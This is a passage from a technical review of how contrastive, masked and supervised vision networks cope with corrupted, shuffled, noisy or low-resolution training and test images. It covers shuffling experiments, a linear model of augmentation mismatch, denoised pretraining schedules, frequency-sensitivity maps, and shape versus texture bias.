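The same network did worse on larger images. The researchers trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, under eight kinds of damage. MoCo v2's accuracy dropped by 28.0% on average. The paper's text gives 6.65% for the supervised network, but the eight drops in its table average 11.0%, so the gap is about 17 points, not 21. Under the most harmful setting, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 58.2% for the supervised network and from 74.4% to 30.9% for MoCo v2. Even the finest local shuffle, within blocks about two pixels wide, lowered accuracy by 6.8% for MoCo v2 and 2.3% for the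 supervised network.

Shuffling keeps every pixel value somewhere in the picture, so a network could in principle learn to undo it, whereas no network can restore detail that downsampling has removed. The drops from shuffling therefore measure how hard the rearranged images are to learn from, not how much information they have lost.

The architecture matters too. With small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, shuffling reduced performance by an average of 16.3% for the contrastive MoCo v3 and 14.4% for the supervised network, a much smaller gap than on ImageNet-100. Under strong brightening, performance fell less for MoCo v3 (18.1%) than for the supervised network (22.0%). The researchers suspect that shuffling affects transformers less because they already process an image as a set of patches.

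Contrastive learning does not suffer from every flaw in its training data. Training on a synthetic copy of CIFAR-10, made by a generative network, lowered accuracy on real test images from 87.8% to 80.0% for the supervised network, but only from 82.6% to 82.2% for MoCo v2. One possible reason is that some synthetic pictures don't look much like the category they are labelled as, which misleads only a network that learns from labels. MoCo v2 also lost less accuracy than the supervised network when some categories had far fewer pictures than others.

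### Testing the damaged networks on clean images

Cole and colleagues, who tested only on clean images, assumed that the change from damaged to clean images was about equally hard for both kinds of network. The appendix to *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* includes results on both damaged and clean test images, so this assumption can be checked for shuffling. The table below averages the relative drops over the four shuffles. The clean accuracies match, so each row appears to describe the same networks.

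| Network pretrained on shuffled CIFAR-10 | Drop on shuffled test images | Drop on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 17.0% | 39.3% |
| MoCo v2 | 22.9% | 44.8% |

Moving to clean test images added about 22 points to both drops, so the mismatch between training and test images hurt the two networks about equally. In Cole and colleagues' experiment, the supervised network lost only 6.5 points in total after 4x downsampling, so the mismatch can account for at most that much of its loss. If the mismatch hurt SimCLR by a similar amount, poor features would account for more than 27 of the 34 points it lost. This evidence is indirect because shuffling changes an image very differently from downsampling, but it favours Cole and colleagues' interpretation.

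### Damage before or after augmentation

The researchers who ran the shuffling experiments suspected that the damage interferes with augmentation, particularly random cropping. Cropping works as an augmentation because part of an ordinary photograph still looks like a photograph. A crop from a shuffled picture contains pieces of several patches, cut at arbitrary places and then enlarged. The patches appear in different positions and at different sizes each time, so the network can't easily learn where each one belongs.

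To test this explanation, the researchers reversed the order, cropping and augmenting each intact image before shuffling the result. This gave every training image the same patch layout as the test images. The table lists nearest-neighbour accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | Global 4×4 | Global 8×8 | Local 4×4 | Local 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, damage before augmentation | 82.55% | 65.43% | 59.49% | 59.62% | 70.14% |
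| MoCo v2, damage after augmentation | 82.55% | 77.63% | 73.48% | 78.12% | 81.25% |
| Supervised, damage after augmentation | 92.23% | 85.92% | 80.58% | 83.61% | 89.96% |
| Supervised, no augmentation | 87.66% | 77.37% | 71.86% | 73.30% | 82.34% |

Under the 4×4 global shuffle, changing the order of shuffling and augmentation raised MoCo v2's accuracy from 65.43% to 77.63%, recovering about 70% of the lost accuracy. Averaged over the four shuffles, MoCo v2's relative drop in accuracy fell from 22.9% to 6.0%, while the supervised network's fell from 17.0% to 7.8%, so MoCo v2 became slightly more robust by this measure. Both MoCo v2 runs had the same objective and the same damage, and a fixed shuffle keeps every pixel in either order. This is strong evidence that most of MoCo v2's drop in accuracy came from the interaction between shuffling and augmentation.

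Another advantage of supervised learning is that it doesn't require augmentation. The supervised network trained without augmentation had an average drop of 13.0%, compared with 17.0% for the one trained on crops of shuffled pictures. Contrastive learning requires augmentation because the two views of an image would otherwise be identical.

Reversing the order identifies the cause but isn't a practical remedy, because images from a bad camera are already damaged before augmentation begins. A similar change would be useful in Cole and colleagues' experiment, which downsampled whole photographs before cropping them. Downsampling each crop after enlarging it would give all the views the same resolution. If SimCLR then did much better, cropping would be at least part of the cause. The result would be harder to interpret than with shuffling, though, because crops from sharp photographs also contain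 more information about the object.

### A linear model of the problem

Van Assel and colleagues explain the weakness more generally, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its networks are linear, so each feature is a weighted sum of the input values. The images vary in *k* directions that matter for the task and in others that contain only random noise. The noise is drawn once for each training image, so two views of the same image share it.

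Augmentation adds fresh random variation to each view. Part of it is ordinary variation, with variance θ in a given direction, and the rest is α times a new draw from the dataset's noise distribution. So α measures how well the augmentation matches the damage. At α = 0 the augmentation contains nothing designed to imitate the noise, and at α = 1 it adds as much noise as the images already have.

Consider first a supervised network and a noise direction with variance λ. With many training images, the weight that the network gives to this direction is approximately

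$$v \approx \frac{c}{(1+\alpha^2)\lambda+\theta}$$

where *c* is the average product of the label and the noise over the training set. The noise has nothing to do with the label, so *c* shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. With enough images, the supervised network ignores the noise whatever the augmentation.

A network that matches two views has no labels with which to detect that the noise is irrelevant. Van Assel and colleagues call such methods joint-embedding methods, and they include SimCLR, BYOL and DINO. In the linear model, the network gives each direction a score, namely the share of its variance that stays the same between views:

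$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{s+a}$$

Here *s* is the variance between images and *a* is the variance that augmentation adds. The network keeps the *k* directions with the highest scores. Noise that is identical in both views is very useful for matching them, and collecting more images doesn't help, because each new image has its own fixed noise. If δ is the lowest score among the directions that matter, the network discards a noise direction only if

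$$\alpha^2 > \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} - \frac{\theta}{\lambda}$$

For example, suppose the one useful direction has variance 4 and ordinary augmentation adds variance 1 to it, so its score is 0.8. A noise direction that ordinary augmentation leaves alone has a score of 1 at α = 0, so the network keeps the noise instead of the useful feature. To reverse this, α² must exceed 0.25, which means the added noise must be of the same kind as the noise already in the images and have more than half its standard deviation.

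For reconstruction methods such as MAE, the score is instead *s*/√(*s* + *a*). It rises with the size of the variation because a network that has to reproduce the pixels reduces its error most by predicting whatever varies most. The table gives the value that α must exceed in the same example.

| Noise variance | Joint-embedding | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | No matching needed |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
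| 10 | 0.5 | 1.46 |

Reconstruction is predicted to cope better with weak noise, and joint-embedding with strong noise. Results from deep networks fit the prediction for strong noise. When models were trained on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, increasing the corruption from its mildest to its strongest setting reduced the accuracy of MAE, a reconstruction method, by 25.1% on average, compared with 12.4% for BYOL and 10.5% for DINO, which are joint-embedding methods.

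One of the corruptions in that experiment, pixelation, resembles downsampling because it replaces small areas with uniform blocks. From the mildest to the strongest setting, BYOL fell from 66.7% to 58.7%, DINO from 68.7% to 60.2%, and MAE from 64.9% to 46.8%. BYOL and DINO lost about 12%, far less than the 53% that SimCLR lost with 4x downsampling in Cole and colleagues' experiment. These losses are not directly comparable, because the BYOL and DINO losses are measured from mildly pixelated images and the SimCLR loss from clean ones. Still, the difference makes it doubtful that every contrastive method fails on low-resolution training images as badly as SimCLR did. The pixelation experiment included no supervised network, so it can't show whether labels would have helped.

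The linear model assumes that damage adds noise in directions separate from the useful ones, as Van Assel and colleagues acknowledge. Clean downsampling only removes useful detail, so the model doesn't explain why it should hurt SimCLR more than a supervised network. Nearest-neighbour downsampling also adds aliased patterns, which are false detail. These patterns are fixed in each image and visible in both views, and SimCLR's usual augmentations don't imitate them. If Cole and colleagues used nearest-neighbour resizing, the model could explain why these patterns would have harmed SimCLR in particular.

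### What the CIFAR-10 comparison damaged

Van Assel and colleagues damaged the training images in the CIFAR-10 comparison where SimCLR did worse than a supervised network. They gave each image a single corruption that stayed the same throughout training. Both networks were ResNet-50s trained for 1,000 passes without blur, and the researchers repeated every run with five random seeds.

The test images in this comparison most likely had the same damage as the training images, though the paper doesn't say so outright. A companion experiment on the same networks used test images with the same type and strength of corruption as the training set, and the paper reports results on clean test images separately. SimCLR's accuracy under fog also fits this reading. It was 49.0% at the second-highest strength in the companion experiment and about 40% at its lowest in the comparison.

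This comparison therefore doesn't contradict the finding that SimCLR matched its supervised controls when only the test images were distorted. Both studies matched the augmentations, so the stage at which the images were damaged is a likely reason for the different outcomes, though the datasets and kinds of damage also differed.

### Adding the same damage as an augmentation

If poorly matched augmentations cause the problem, adding the right kind of noise to each view should reduce it. Van Assel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. After SimCLR's other augmentations, they added the same kind of corruption already in the dataset, at strength 1 or 2.

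The largest gains came from adding fog. With the original fog at strength 4, the added fog raised SimCLR's accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1%. At strength 5, it raised accuracy from 43.5% to 70.9% for VICReg, a joint-embedding method that explicitly keeps its features varied and uncorrelated. The added corruption didn't have to be as strong as the original, which matters in practice because an engineer may know what kind of noise a camera produces but not exactly how much.

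The overall count is less convincing. Additional corruption improved SimCLR in 67.5% of the 80 combinations of corruption type and strength. If "improved" means that the better of the two added strengths beat no addition, chance alone would produce an improvement in about two thirds of combinations. BYOL improved in 60% of its cases and VICReg in 85%, but these figures cover only four corruptions. The results are more consistent on clean test images, where both methods improved in 85% of cases.

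The benefit also depended on the type and strength of the damage. Additional corruption helped with fog, Gaussian blur and glass blur at every strength, but not with brightness changes or with spatter, which covers parts of the image. For impulse noise and JPEG compression, it worked better when the original damage was mild. A likely reason is that heavy impulse noise has already overwritten many of the true pixel values, and further corruption overwrites more.

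### From denoised to noisy images

*Ditch the Denoiser* describes a different remedy, training the network on easier images first. Its experiments use DINOv2 and mostly Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 50, 100 or 255 on a 0–255 pixel scale. Even σ = 50 is stronger than the 1% salt-and-pepper noise that SimCLR tolerated in Cole and colleagues' experiment. Its root-mean-square error before clipping and resizing is about 0.2 on a 0–1 scale, compared with roughly 0.056 for the salt-and-pepper noise.

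The method first trains a denoiser, Neighbor2Neighbor, without any clean images. The denoiser takes two smaller images from neighbouring pixels of one noisy picture and learns to predict one from the other. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar true values but independent noise, so the best prediction is close to the true image. DINOv2 then trains on the denoised pictures, followed by the original noisy ones. After that, the denoiser is no longer needed.

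The researchers trained on a version of ImageNet-100 with 50,000 training images, using 140 passes on denoised images and 60 on noisy ones. They also tried longer schedules. The table shows linear-probe accuracy at σ = 100. In every row after the first, the test images were also noisy, except for the network that always uses the denoiser, which was tested on denoised images.

| Training | 200 passes | 500 passes | 1,000 passes |
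|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.1% | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| Noisy images only | 55.4% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| Denoised, then noisy | 68.1% | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Denoised images throughout | 69.0% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

In the shortest schedule, starting with denoised images recovered 12.7 of the 18.7 points lost to noise. Longer training on noisy images alone also narrowed the gap to clean training, from 18.7 to 9.8 points. The benefit of the denoised start fell to 2.0 points after 1,000 passes, which means much of the benefit was faster learning. *Ditch the Denoiser* emphasises that even with mild noise, longer training and more data never closed the gap completely.

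The researchers found that the second stage has to restart the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Training normally lowers this rate over time, so a network that continues without a restart can barely adapt to the noisy images. Starting with denoised images gave nearly twice the improvement of restarting the learning rate alone, and combining the two gave more than the sum of their separate gains.

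At σ = 255, where people cannot recognise many pictures, this two-stage schedule still left a large gap. The researchers therefore kept a frozen copy of the network from the denoised stage as an additional teacher. The frozen teacher receives the denoised image and the student receives the noisy one, with the same crops and flips, and an extra loss term pulls the student's output towards the teacher's. On the full ImageNet dataset, this raised accuracy from 51.0% to 55.8%, compared with 53.5% for the two-stage schedule without the extra teacher. Part of the teacher's benefit may come from extra computation, because the teacher and student each trained for 100 passes and shared only the first 30.

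The researchers also tested these networks on clean images. On the full ImageNet dataset, DINOv2 scored 79.0% after training on clean images. After training on noise with σ = 100, it scored 74.1% on clean images and 70.7% on noisy ones. The noise-trained network therefore did better on clean images than on noisy ones, whereas the networks trained on shuffled pictures did worse on clean images than on shuffled ones. Removing noise makes an object easier to recognise, but undoing a shuffle produces an arrangement the network never saw in training.

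Starting training with denoised images helped all six self-supervised methods tested on ImageNet-100 at σ = 100, but the gains varied widely. DINOv2 gained 12.7 points, iBOT (a related method that also predicts the features of masked patches) gained 5.8, and DINO gained 4.2. SimCLR gained only 2.1, from 59.0% to 61.1%. This approach therefore seems to suit DINOv2 and its relatives better than SimCLR. The experiments show that the weakness can be partly repaired, but they included no supervised network, so they can't show whether supervised learning would have avoided it.

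*Self-Soupervision* (2026) also introduces corrupted images late, by training the network further on them. The experiments with restarts suggest that the learning rate matters for any method of this kind, because a network whose learning rate has already fallen close to zero will change little.

### Recovering from low-resolution pretraining

*FastDINOv2* (2025) applies a similar schedule to fine detail. DINOv2 trains on images that contain only low frequencies for the first 75% of training, then on full images with patches of noise added as an augmentation. The resulting model's linear-probe accuracy is competitive with that of ordinary DINOv2 training.

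A contrastive network can therefore train mostly on images without fine detail and still learn good features, as long as it also trains on sharp images before the end. SimCLR may have failed in Cole and colleagues' experiment more because it never had sharp images than because blurred ones did permanent harm. Supervised networks in earlier work did not recover from early training on distorted images, but they had a different objective, and the distortions may have been harder to unlearn than a simple loss of detail.

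An engineer with a large archive of low-resolution photographs and a smaller set of sharp ones could try the same approach by pretraining on the archive and then restarting on the sharp images. *FastDINOv2* doesn't establish how few sharp images would be enough, because its low-frequency images come from a dataset that is sharp throughout. The approach can't help an engineer who has only low-resolution images, since no training schedule can supply detail that is missing from all the training images. The most direct test would be to take the SimCLR network pretrained at a quarter of the resolution, continue its training on clean ImageNet with a restarted learning rate, and measure how many of the lost 34 points it regains.

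## Which image statistics each kind of model relies on

DINOv2 can learn mostly from images without fine detail. To find out which spatial frequencies a trained network uses, researchers can add noise in a narrow band of frequencies or filter the band out. A drop in accuracy from the noise shows that the network is sensitive to noise in that band, while a drop from filtering shows that it was using information in the band. A network can be sensitive to noise in a band without using the information there, and the reverse is also possible.

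| Noise in the band | Removing the band | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | The network uses the band, and noise there disturbs it |
| Harmless | Harmful | The network uses the band but tolerates noise in it |
| Harmful | Harmless | The network responds to the band without needing it |
| Harmless | Harmless | The network ignores the band or finds the same information elsewhere |

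Photographs are redundant, so when part of the image is lost, a network can often find the same information in the rest. A sharp edge, for example, has power at all frequencies, so a network can still locate it from the low frequencies when the high ones are removed.

Filtering can also lower accuracy simply because filtered images look unlike the training images. Training the network on filtered images avoids this problem, but then the test shows whether a network can classify images without the removed frequency band, not whether a network trained on unfiltered images uses that band.

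Cole and colleagues' results roughly fit a pattern in which adding noise does not harm SimCLR's performance but removing fine detail does. Most studies of spatial frequency only add noise, which can't show whether a network uses fine detail robustly or ignores it.

### How a texture feature can survive noise

A simple calculation shows how a network can tolerate noise in detail that it needs. Suppose one surface has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between brightness 0.4 and 0.6, and another is plain grey with brightness 0.5. The average absolute difference between horizontally adjacent pixels distinguishes them, since it is 0.2 on the stripes and 0 on the plain surface.

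Now add salt-and-pepper noise with probability *p*. Both pixels of a pair stay intact with probability (1 − *p*)². If the noise hits either of them, the difference averages 0.5 on both surfaces. The expected values of the feature are therefore

$$\text{striped} = 0.2(1-p)^2 + 0.5\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]$$

$$\text{plain} = 0.5\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]$$

| Image | Striped surface | Plain surface |
|---|---|---|
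| Clean | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 1% noise | 0.206 | 0.010 |
| 10% noise | 0.257 | 0.095 |
| Half resolution | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At 1% noise the feature hardly changes. Only about 2% of neighbouring pairs have a badly wrong difference, such as 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.2. The average over 1,000 pairs varies by about 0.002 from one sample of noise to another.

Halving the resolution removes the difference between the surfaces. Averaging each pair of pixels turns the stripes into uniform grey. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only the light stripes or only the dark ones, which also leaves a uniform surface. Averaging over positions cannot restore the stripes.

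The calculation also shows why noise can do more harm when it is present only at test time. With 10% noise, the plain surface scores 0.095, almost half the score of clean stripes, so a classifier trained on clean images might misclassify the noise as texture. A network trained on noisy images can learn to correct for this offset, because the striped surface still scores 0.162 higher than the plain one.

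The feature compares neighbouring pixels before it averages. If a network averaged the pixels first, it would remove the stripes along with the noise.

### Pooling, kernels and input resolution

Real networks also average over positions, in pooling layers. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested whether this averaging protects networks from noise. They added Gaussian noise to the test images of 1,174 pretrained models and trained some ResNets, changing one part at a time.

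After its first convolution, a standard ResNet-50 has a max-pooling layer, which takes the largest value in each small window. Replacing it with a layer that takes the average raised accuracy on noisy pictures of aircraft from 27.3% to 43.1%, and on noisy pictures of pets from 41.8% to 49.3%. On birds the gain was only 0.7 points, less than the variation between runs. The change reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly. In a 101-layer ResNet, it lowered accuracy on clean aircraft from 71.0% to 69.6% and raised accuracy on noisy ones from 39.1% to 49.5%.

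Kim and colleagues explain the difference with a short proof. If each of the *k* values in a window has independent noise with variance σ², the average has a mean squared error of σ²/*k*. The maximum tends to be a value that the noise has increased. For four equal values with σ = 1, the mean squared error is 0.25 for the average and 1.55 for the maximum.

Salt-and-pepper noise has a similar effect. At 1% noise, 0.5% of the values in a grey area turn white. The maximum of a 3-by-3 window is white if any of its nine values is white, which happens in 4.4% of windows.

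These results support the averaging explanation, and the small change in clean accuracy suggests that average pooling preserves most of the useful detail. However, the experiments added noise without removing detail, so they test only the part of the argument about noise. Pooling also can't explain why SimCLR lost more from downsampling than the supervised network did, because both were ResNet-50s.

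Kim and colleagues also recommend larger kernels in the first layer, which in a vision transformer means larger patches. They prove that the noise energy passing through a smoothing filter falls with the square of the filter's width, so widening patches from 16 to 32 pixels should cut that energy to a quarter. As evidence, they report that one transformer with 16-pixel patches rose 375 places in the ranking of all 1,174 models when noise was added, while its counterpart with 32-pixel patches rose 506.

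Ranks are a poor measure here because the model with larger patches started much lower and had more room to rise. Its accuracy fell from 74.9% to 58.4%, a relative drop of 22.0%, while that of the model with smaller patches fell from 79.2% to 62.2%, a relative drop of 21.4%. The model with larger patches had a slightly larger relative drop in all four supervised pairs at an input size of 224 pixels. The theorem may be correct for a single smoothing filter, but these results don't show that larger patches make a whole transformer more robust.

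The evidence on input resolution is stronger. In all ten pairs of transformers that differ only in taking 224-pixel or 384-pixel images, noise caused a smaller relative drop in accuracy at 224 pixels. In several pairs, the lower-resolution model was also more accurate on noisy images, though less accurate on clean ones. The proposed reason is that properly shrinking a noisy image averages neighbouring pixels. Going from 384 to 224 pixels this way leaves about a third of the noise energy per pixel.

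Reducing the resolution of a noisy image removes some noise along with some detail, and whether this helps depends on how much the network relies on that detail.

### Maps of sensitivity to each frequency

Yin and colleagues developed a way to measure a network's sensitivity to every frequency separately. They take a wave *U* with a single spatial frequency (*i*, *j*), scale it to a fixed strength *v*, and add it to or subtract it from each test image *X*:

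$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}, \qquad r \in \{-1, 1\}$$

The sign *r* is chosen at random, and each colour channel is perturbed independently. The network's error rate on the altered images gives one point on a map, and repeating the test at other frequencies gives the other points. For ImageNet, *v* was 15.7, which over 224 by 224 pixels is a root-mean-square change of 0.07 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

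A conventionally trained ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to waves added to images, except at the lowest frequencies. Some waves reduced its accuracy to below 30%, although people could still recognise the images easily.

Such a map shows where noise does harm, but not which frequencies contain useful information. To find out, the researchers trained and tested networks on heavily filtered images. A network given only low frequencies classified more than 30% of ImageNet images correctly, even though the pictures looked like blobs of colour. A network given only high frequencies reached 50%, using detail almost invisible to people. Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain a lot of information about categories, and supervised networks can learn to use either.

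Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 behind a milder filter, which passes only frequencies up to about 22 cycles per image, slightly fewer than a clean 4x downsampling would keep. The network reached 70.8% on ImageNet, 5.4 points below the ordinary network's 76.2%. The supervised network in Cole and colleagues' 4x experiment lost a similar amount, 6.5 points. Yin and colleagues' filter creates no aliased patterns, so their result confirms that supervised learning can work without most fine detail.

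The appendix also gives accuracies on several corruptions from ImageNet-C, averaged over five strengths.

| Network | Clean | Impulse noise | Pixelation | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2% | 42.1% | 58.3% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| Gaussian noise in training | 74.3% | 67.9% | 61.7% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| Low-pass filter | 70.8% | 47.4% | 67.9% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| AutoAugment | 77.3% | 58.3% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 56.6% |

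Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under impulse noise by almost 26 points, but lowered it by about 10 points in fog and 9 under low contrast. According to Yin and colleagues, this happens because noise training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, and fog and low contrast mainly change the low ones. The network with the filter has the same weakness because it can use only low frequencies.

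The trade-off can be avoided. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image changes, improved accuracy on all four corruptions in the table, even after the researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair.

Frequency also can't fully explain robustness. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with this noise added. The training made the network less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have so much of their power at low frequencies.

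All of these networks except an adversarially trained one learned from labels with the same loss. Augmentation alone can therefore change which frequencies a network relies on, and contrastive and supervised training usually use different augmentations.

### Contrastive and masked transformers

Park and colleagues compared two self-supervised vision transformers of the same size, MoCo v3, which is trained contrastively, and SimMIM, a masked image model similar to MAE but with a simpler decoder. They expected the contrastive model to rely more on low frequencies, because its training compares whole images, and the masked model to rely more on high frequencies, because its training fills in individual patches.

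Their Fourier measure applies to the features inside the network, not to the pixels. The transformer divides an image into 14 by 14 patches and computes features for each. The researchers take the Fourier transform of this grid and subtract the log amplitude at the lowest frequency from that at the highest:

$$\Delta = \log A_{\text{high}} - \log A_{\text{low}}$$

MoCo v3's features had much less high-frequency amplitude than SimMIM's, which means they change more smoothly from patch to patch. Park and colleagues conclude that contrastive models mainly use broad structure and masked models use fine texture.

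The measure supports only part of this conclusion, because it shows how much features vary between patches, not how much detail the network uses within them. A grid of 14 by 14 patches can hold at most seven cycles per image, so even its highest frequency is coarse compared with the texture of fur or gravel. If every patch of a lawn had the same "grass" feature, the features would look perfectly smooth even if the network had recognised the grass by its fine texture.

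In a more direct test, the researchers added noise to ImageNet photographs in frequency bands about 11 cycles wide and measured the loss of accuracy with linear probes. High-frequency noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy considerably more than MoCo v3's. After fine-tuning, the gap was smaller but still present.

On Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer indicates the category, MoCo v3 relied more on shape than a supervised transformer did, and SimMIM relied more on texture. SimCLR's augmentations alone had produced a similar shift towards shape in a ResNet-50 trained with supervision, so the transformer result may also come partly from augmentation.

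Park and colleagues found that the two objectives complement each other. They trained a transformer on a weighted sum of both losses, with a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive one. On iNaturalist 2018, a set of species photographs, the transformer scored 68.8%, compared with 66.2% for MoCo v3 and 62.1% for SimMIM. Fourier analysis showed that it amplified high frequencies in its early layers and reduced them in its late ones, so a trained network can use fine detail early on and still end with smooth features.

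Kim and colleagues compared masked and supervised pretraining on ImageNet. They fine-tuned two transformers of the same size on clean images, one pretrained with MAE and the other with labels, and tested them with Gaussian noise.

| Dataset | Supervised, clean | Supervised, noisy | MAE, clean | MAE, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 94.4% | 89.2% | 93.3% | 75.2% |
| Everyday objects | 93.8% | 86.7% | 91.7% | 79.4% |
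| Aircraft | 67.2% | 53.6% | 69.1% | 44.0% |
| Birds | 81.8% | 67.8% | 72.5% | 38.9% |
| Cars | 81.6% | 67.5% | 77.6% | 59.3% |

With noise added, MAE lost more accuracy than the supervised network on all five datasets. On the aircraft dataset, MAE was more accurate on clean images but almost ten points less accurate on noisy ones, so weaker features can't fully explain its larger loss. But the supervised network was trained with much stronger augmentation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective either.

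Preprocessing can also make one kind of training look fragile. CLIP's standard preprocessing divides pixel values by about 0.27, while many supervised transformers divide by 0.5, so the same noise is almost twice as large when it reaches CLIP. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with the other constants, its accuracy on noisy pet images rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. They call preprocessing the core factor, but a supervised transformer scored about 88% or 89% with either set of constants, so most of the gap between the two models remained.

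### A supervised transformer that ignored high-frequency noise

Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, added a supervised network to the band-noise test. They trained a linear classifier on 72 street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset to label each patch as road, building, sky and so on, then tested it on 30 others.

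To make the noise, they drew Gaussian noise ε with a standard deviation of 40 on the 0–255 scale, kept only one band of its frequencies, and added the result to the image:

$$I = I_0 + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(\mathcal{F}(\varepsilon)\odot M_f\right)$$

Here ℱ is the Fourier transform and *M_f* is a mask that equals 1 inside the band and 0 elsewhere. The formula doesn't rescale the noise afterwards, so bands with more frequencies get stronger noise. This may make comparisons between bands unfair, although networks can still be compared fairly within a band.

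Park and colleagues' results led Vanyan and colleagues to expect that DINO would cope best with high-frequency noise and MAE with low-frequency noise. Instead, MAE did worst in every frequency band, and the supervised transformer was "100% robust" to high-frequency noise. Vanyan and colleagues suggest that a network trained to name a picture's main category learns to discard irrelevant fine detail in its last layers.

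The studies agree that masked models are especially vulnerable to high-frequency noise. They disagree about low-frequency noise, which MAE did not withstand any better despite its supposed reliance on fine detail. Low sensitivity to high-frequency noise does not distinguish contrastive models from supervised ones, since the supervised transformer was not affected at all.

Differences in augmentation could again be responsible. DINO was trained with blur and colour changes, the supervised transformer with a varied set of strong augmentations, and MAE with only crops and flips. Vanyan and colleagues mention this possibility but lacked the resources to retrain the networks.

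Blurring the test images removes detail instead of adding noise. As blur increased, MAE's performance fell fastest. DINO, DINOv2 and the supervised transformer lost about the same proportion of their performance under strong blur, though DINOv2 lost less under the mildest blur. Blur therefore harmed the supervised transformer's performance, although high-frequency noise had not.

One explanation is that the model uses fine detail and averages out the noise, as the stripe feature does. But the blur may also have removed more than fine detail. Even the mildest blur used a window of 10 by 10 pixels. If it was a plain average applied to a 224-pixel-wide image, it more than halved the amplitude of every horizontal or vertical wave above about 14 cycles per image, which removed much of the middle of the spectrum.

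There seem to be no published band tests of DINOv3 yet.

### Fitting this with SimCLR's need for fine detail

Park and colleagues' claim that contrastive models rely on low frequencies and Cole and colleagues' finding that SimCLR did badly without high ones may both be right, because the tests were different. Park and colleagues added noise in frequency bands, whereas Cole and colleagues removed fine detail. A network that averages fine texture over many positions would tolerate the noise but still fail when the texture is removed. SimCLR's small loss of accuracy under noise fits this explanation.

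The studies also degraded images at different stages. Park and colleagues did so only when testing networks that had already learned from clean photographs. SimCLR might need fine detail to learn which crops come from the same image, but no longer depend on it once trained. Two results favour this explanation. SimCLR matched its supervised controls on the Tübingen distortions, which included blur, and *FastDINOv2* needed full images only late in training. However, the SimCLR networks in the Tübingen tests had trained with blur, which may have made their features less dependent on detail.

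Architecture may also matter. Cole and colleagues used a convolutional network, whose early layers compare only nearby pixels, whereas a transformer can compare distant patches in its first layer. In Park and colleagues' measurements, contrastive transformers attended over much longer distances than masked ones, especially in their later layers, and their attention often followed the outline of the main object. A contrastive transformer may therefore match crops using broad cues where a ResNet would depend on local ones. This is consistent with the shuffling experiments, in which the gap between contrastive and supervised learning on CIFAR-10 was smaller for transformers than for ResNets.

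The difference between adding noise and removing fine detail is enough to explain the apparent contradiction. Architecture and the stage at which the damage occurs may also contribute, but this is less certain because none of these band tests included a SimCLR ResNet-50.

### Texture and high frequency

Park and colleagues treat high frequencies as texture and low frequencies as shape, and Cole and colleagues attribute the drop in performance from downsampling to lost texture. The split between high and low frequencies only partly matches the split between texture and shape, because textures can be coarse and outlines can be fine.

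Critical-band masking measures how closely the two distinctions correspond. Researchers add noise to one frequency band at a time, and the bands where noise disrupts recognition form the observer's "channel". *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports that people recognise objects in photographs through a channel one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. People use a channel of the same width to recognise letters.

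The networks' spatial-frequency channels were two to four times as wide as the human channel. A one-octave channel might run from 14 to 28 cycles per image, while a three-octave channel could run from 7 to 56. Noise outside the human channel but within the networks' channels therefore harms the networks without affecting people.

Properties of the channel explained 51% of the variation in shape bias between networks, a correlation of about 0.7. Because about half of the variation has some other source, one can't infer a network's reliance on texture from its frequency response alone.

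The channel also explained 66% of the variation in robustness among networks trained on adversarial images (images altered to cause errors). This is only a correlation, and adversarial training increased robustness while making the channel even wider. The evidence therefore doesn't show that narrowing the channel would make networks more robust, though *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* recommends trying it.

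A different approach is to remove shape, texture or colour separately and see which loss harms performance most. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a better test than using pictures with conflicting shape and texture, because a network's answer to those pictures can match only one cue and doesn't show how much the network depends on the other. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of small parts, and not on texture. Modern training methods and architectures, including vision transformers, can greatly reduce this reliance.

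Local shape could explain SimCLR's results better than texture. Small outlines depend on high frequencies, so downsampling destroys them along with texture. JPEG compression, which harmed SimCLR much less, preserves many strong edges, and 1% noise leaves nearly all of an outline intact. All three results are consistent with a network that learns to match crops by their small, sharp outlines. This remains a conjecture, because Burgert and colleagues' comparison was not between SimCLR and supervised learning.

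Pretraining SimCLR on photographs with smoothed surfaces and sharp edges could test whether it needs texture or local shape. Its accuracy should fall about as far as it did after downsampling if it needs texture, and much less if it needs local shape.

Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite images more strongly on texture. Colour mostly survives downsampling, so low resolution might do less harm in medical imaging than it did on ImageNet, and more in satellite imaging.

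## How corruption benchmarks are designed, and how design affects the comparison

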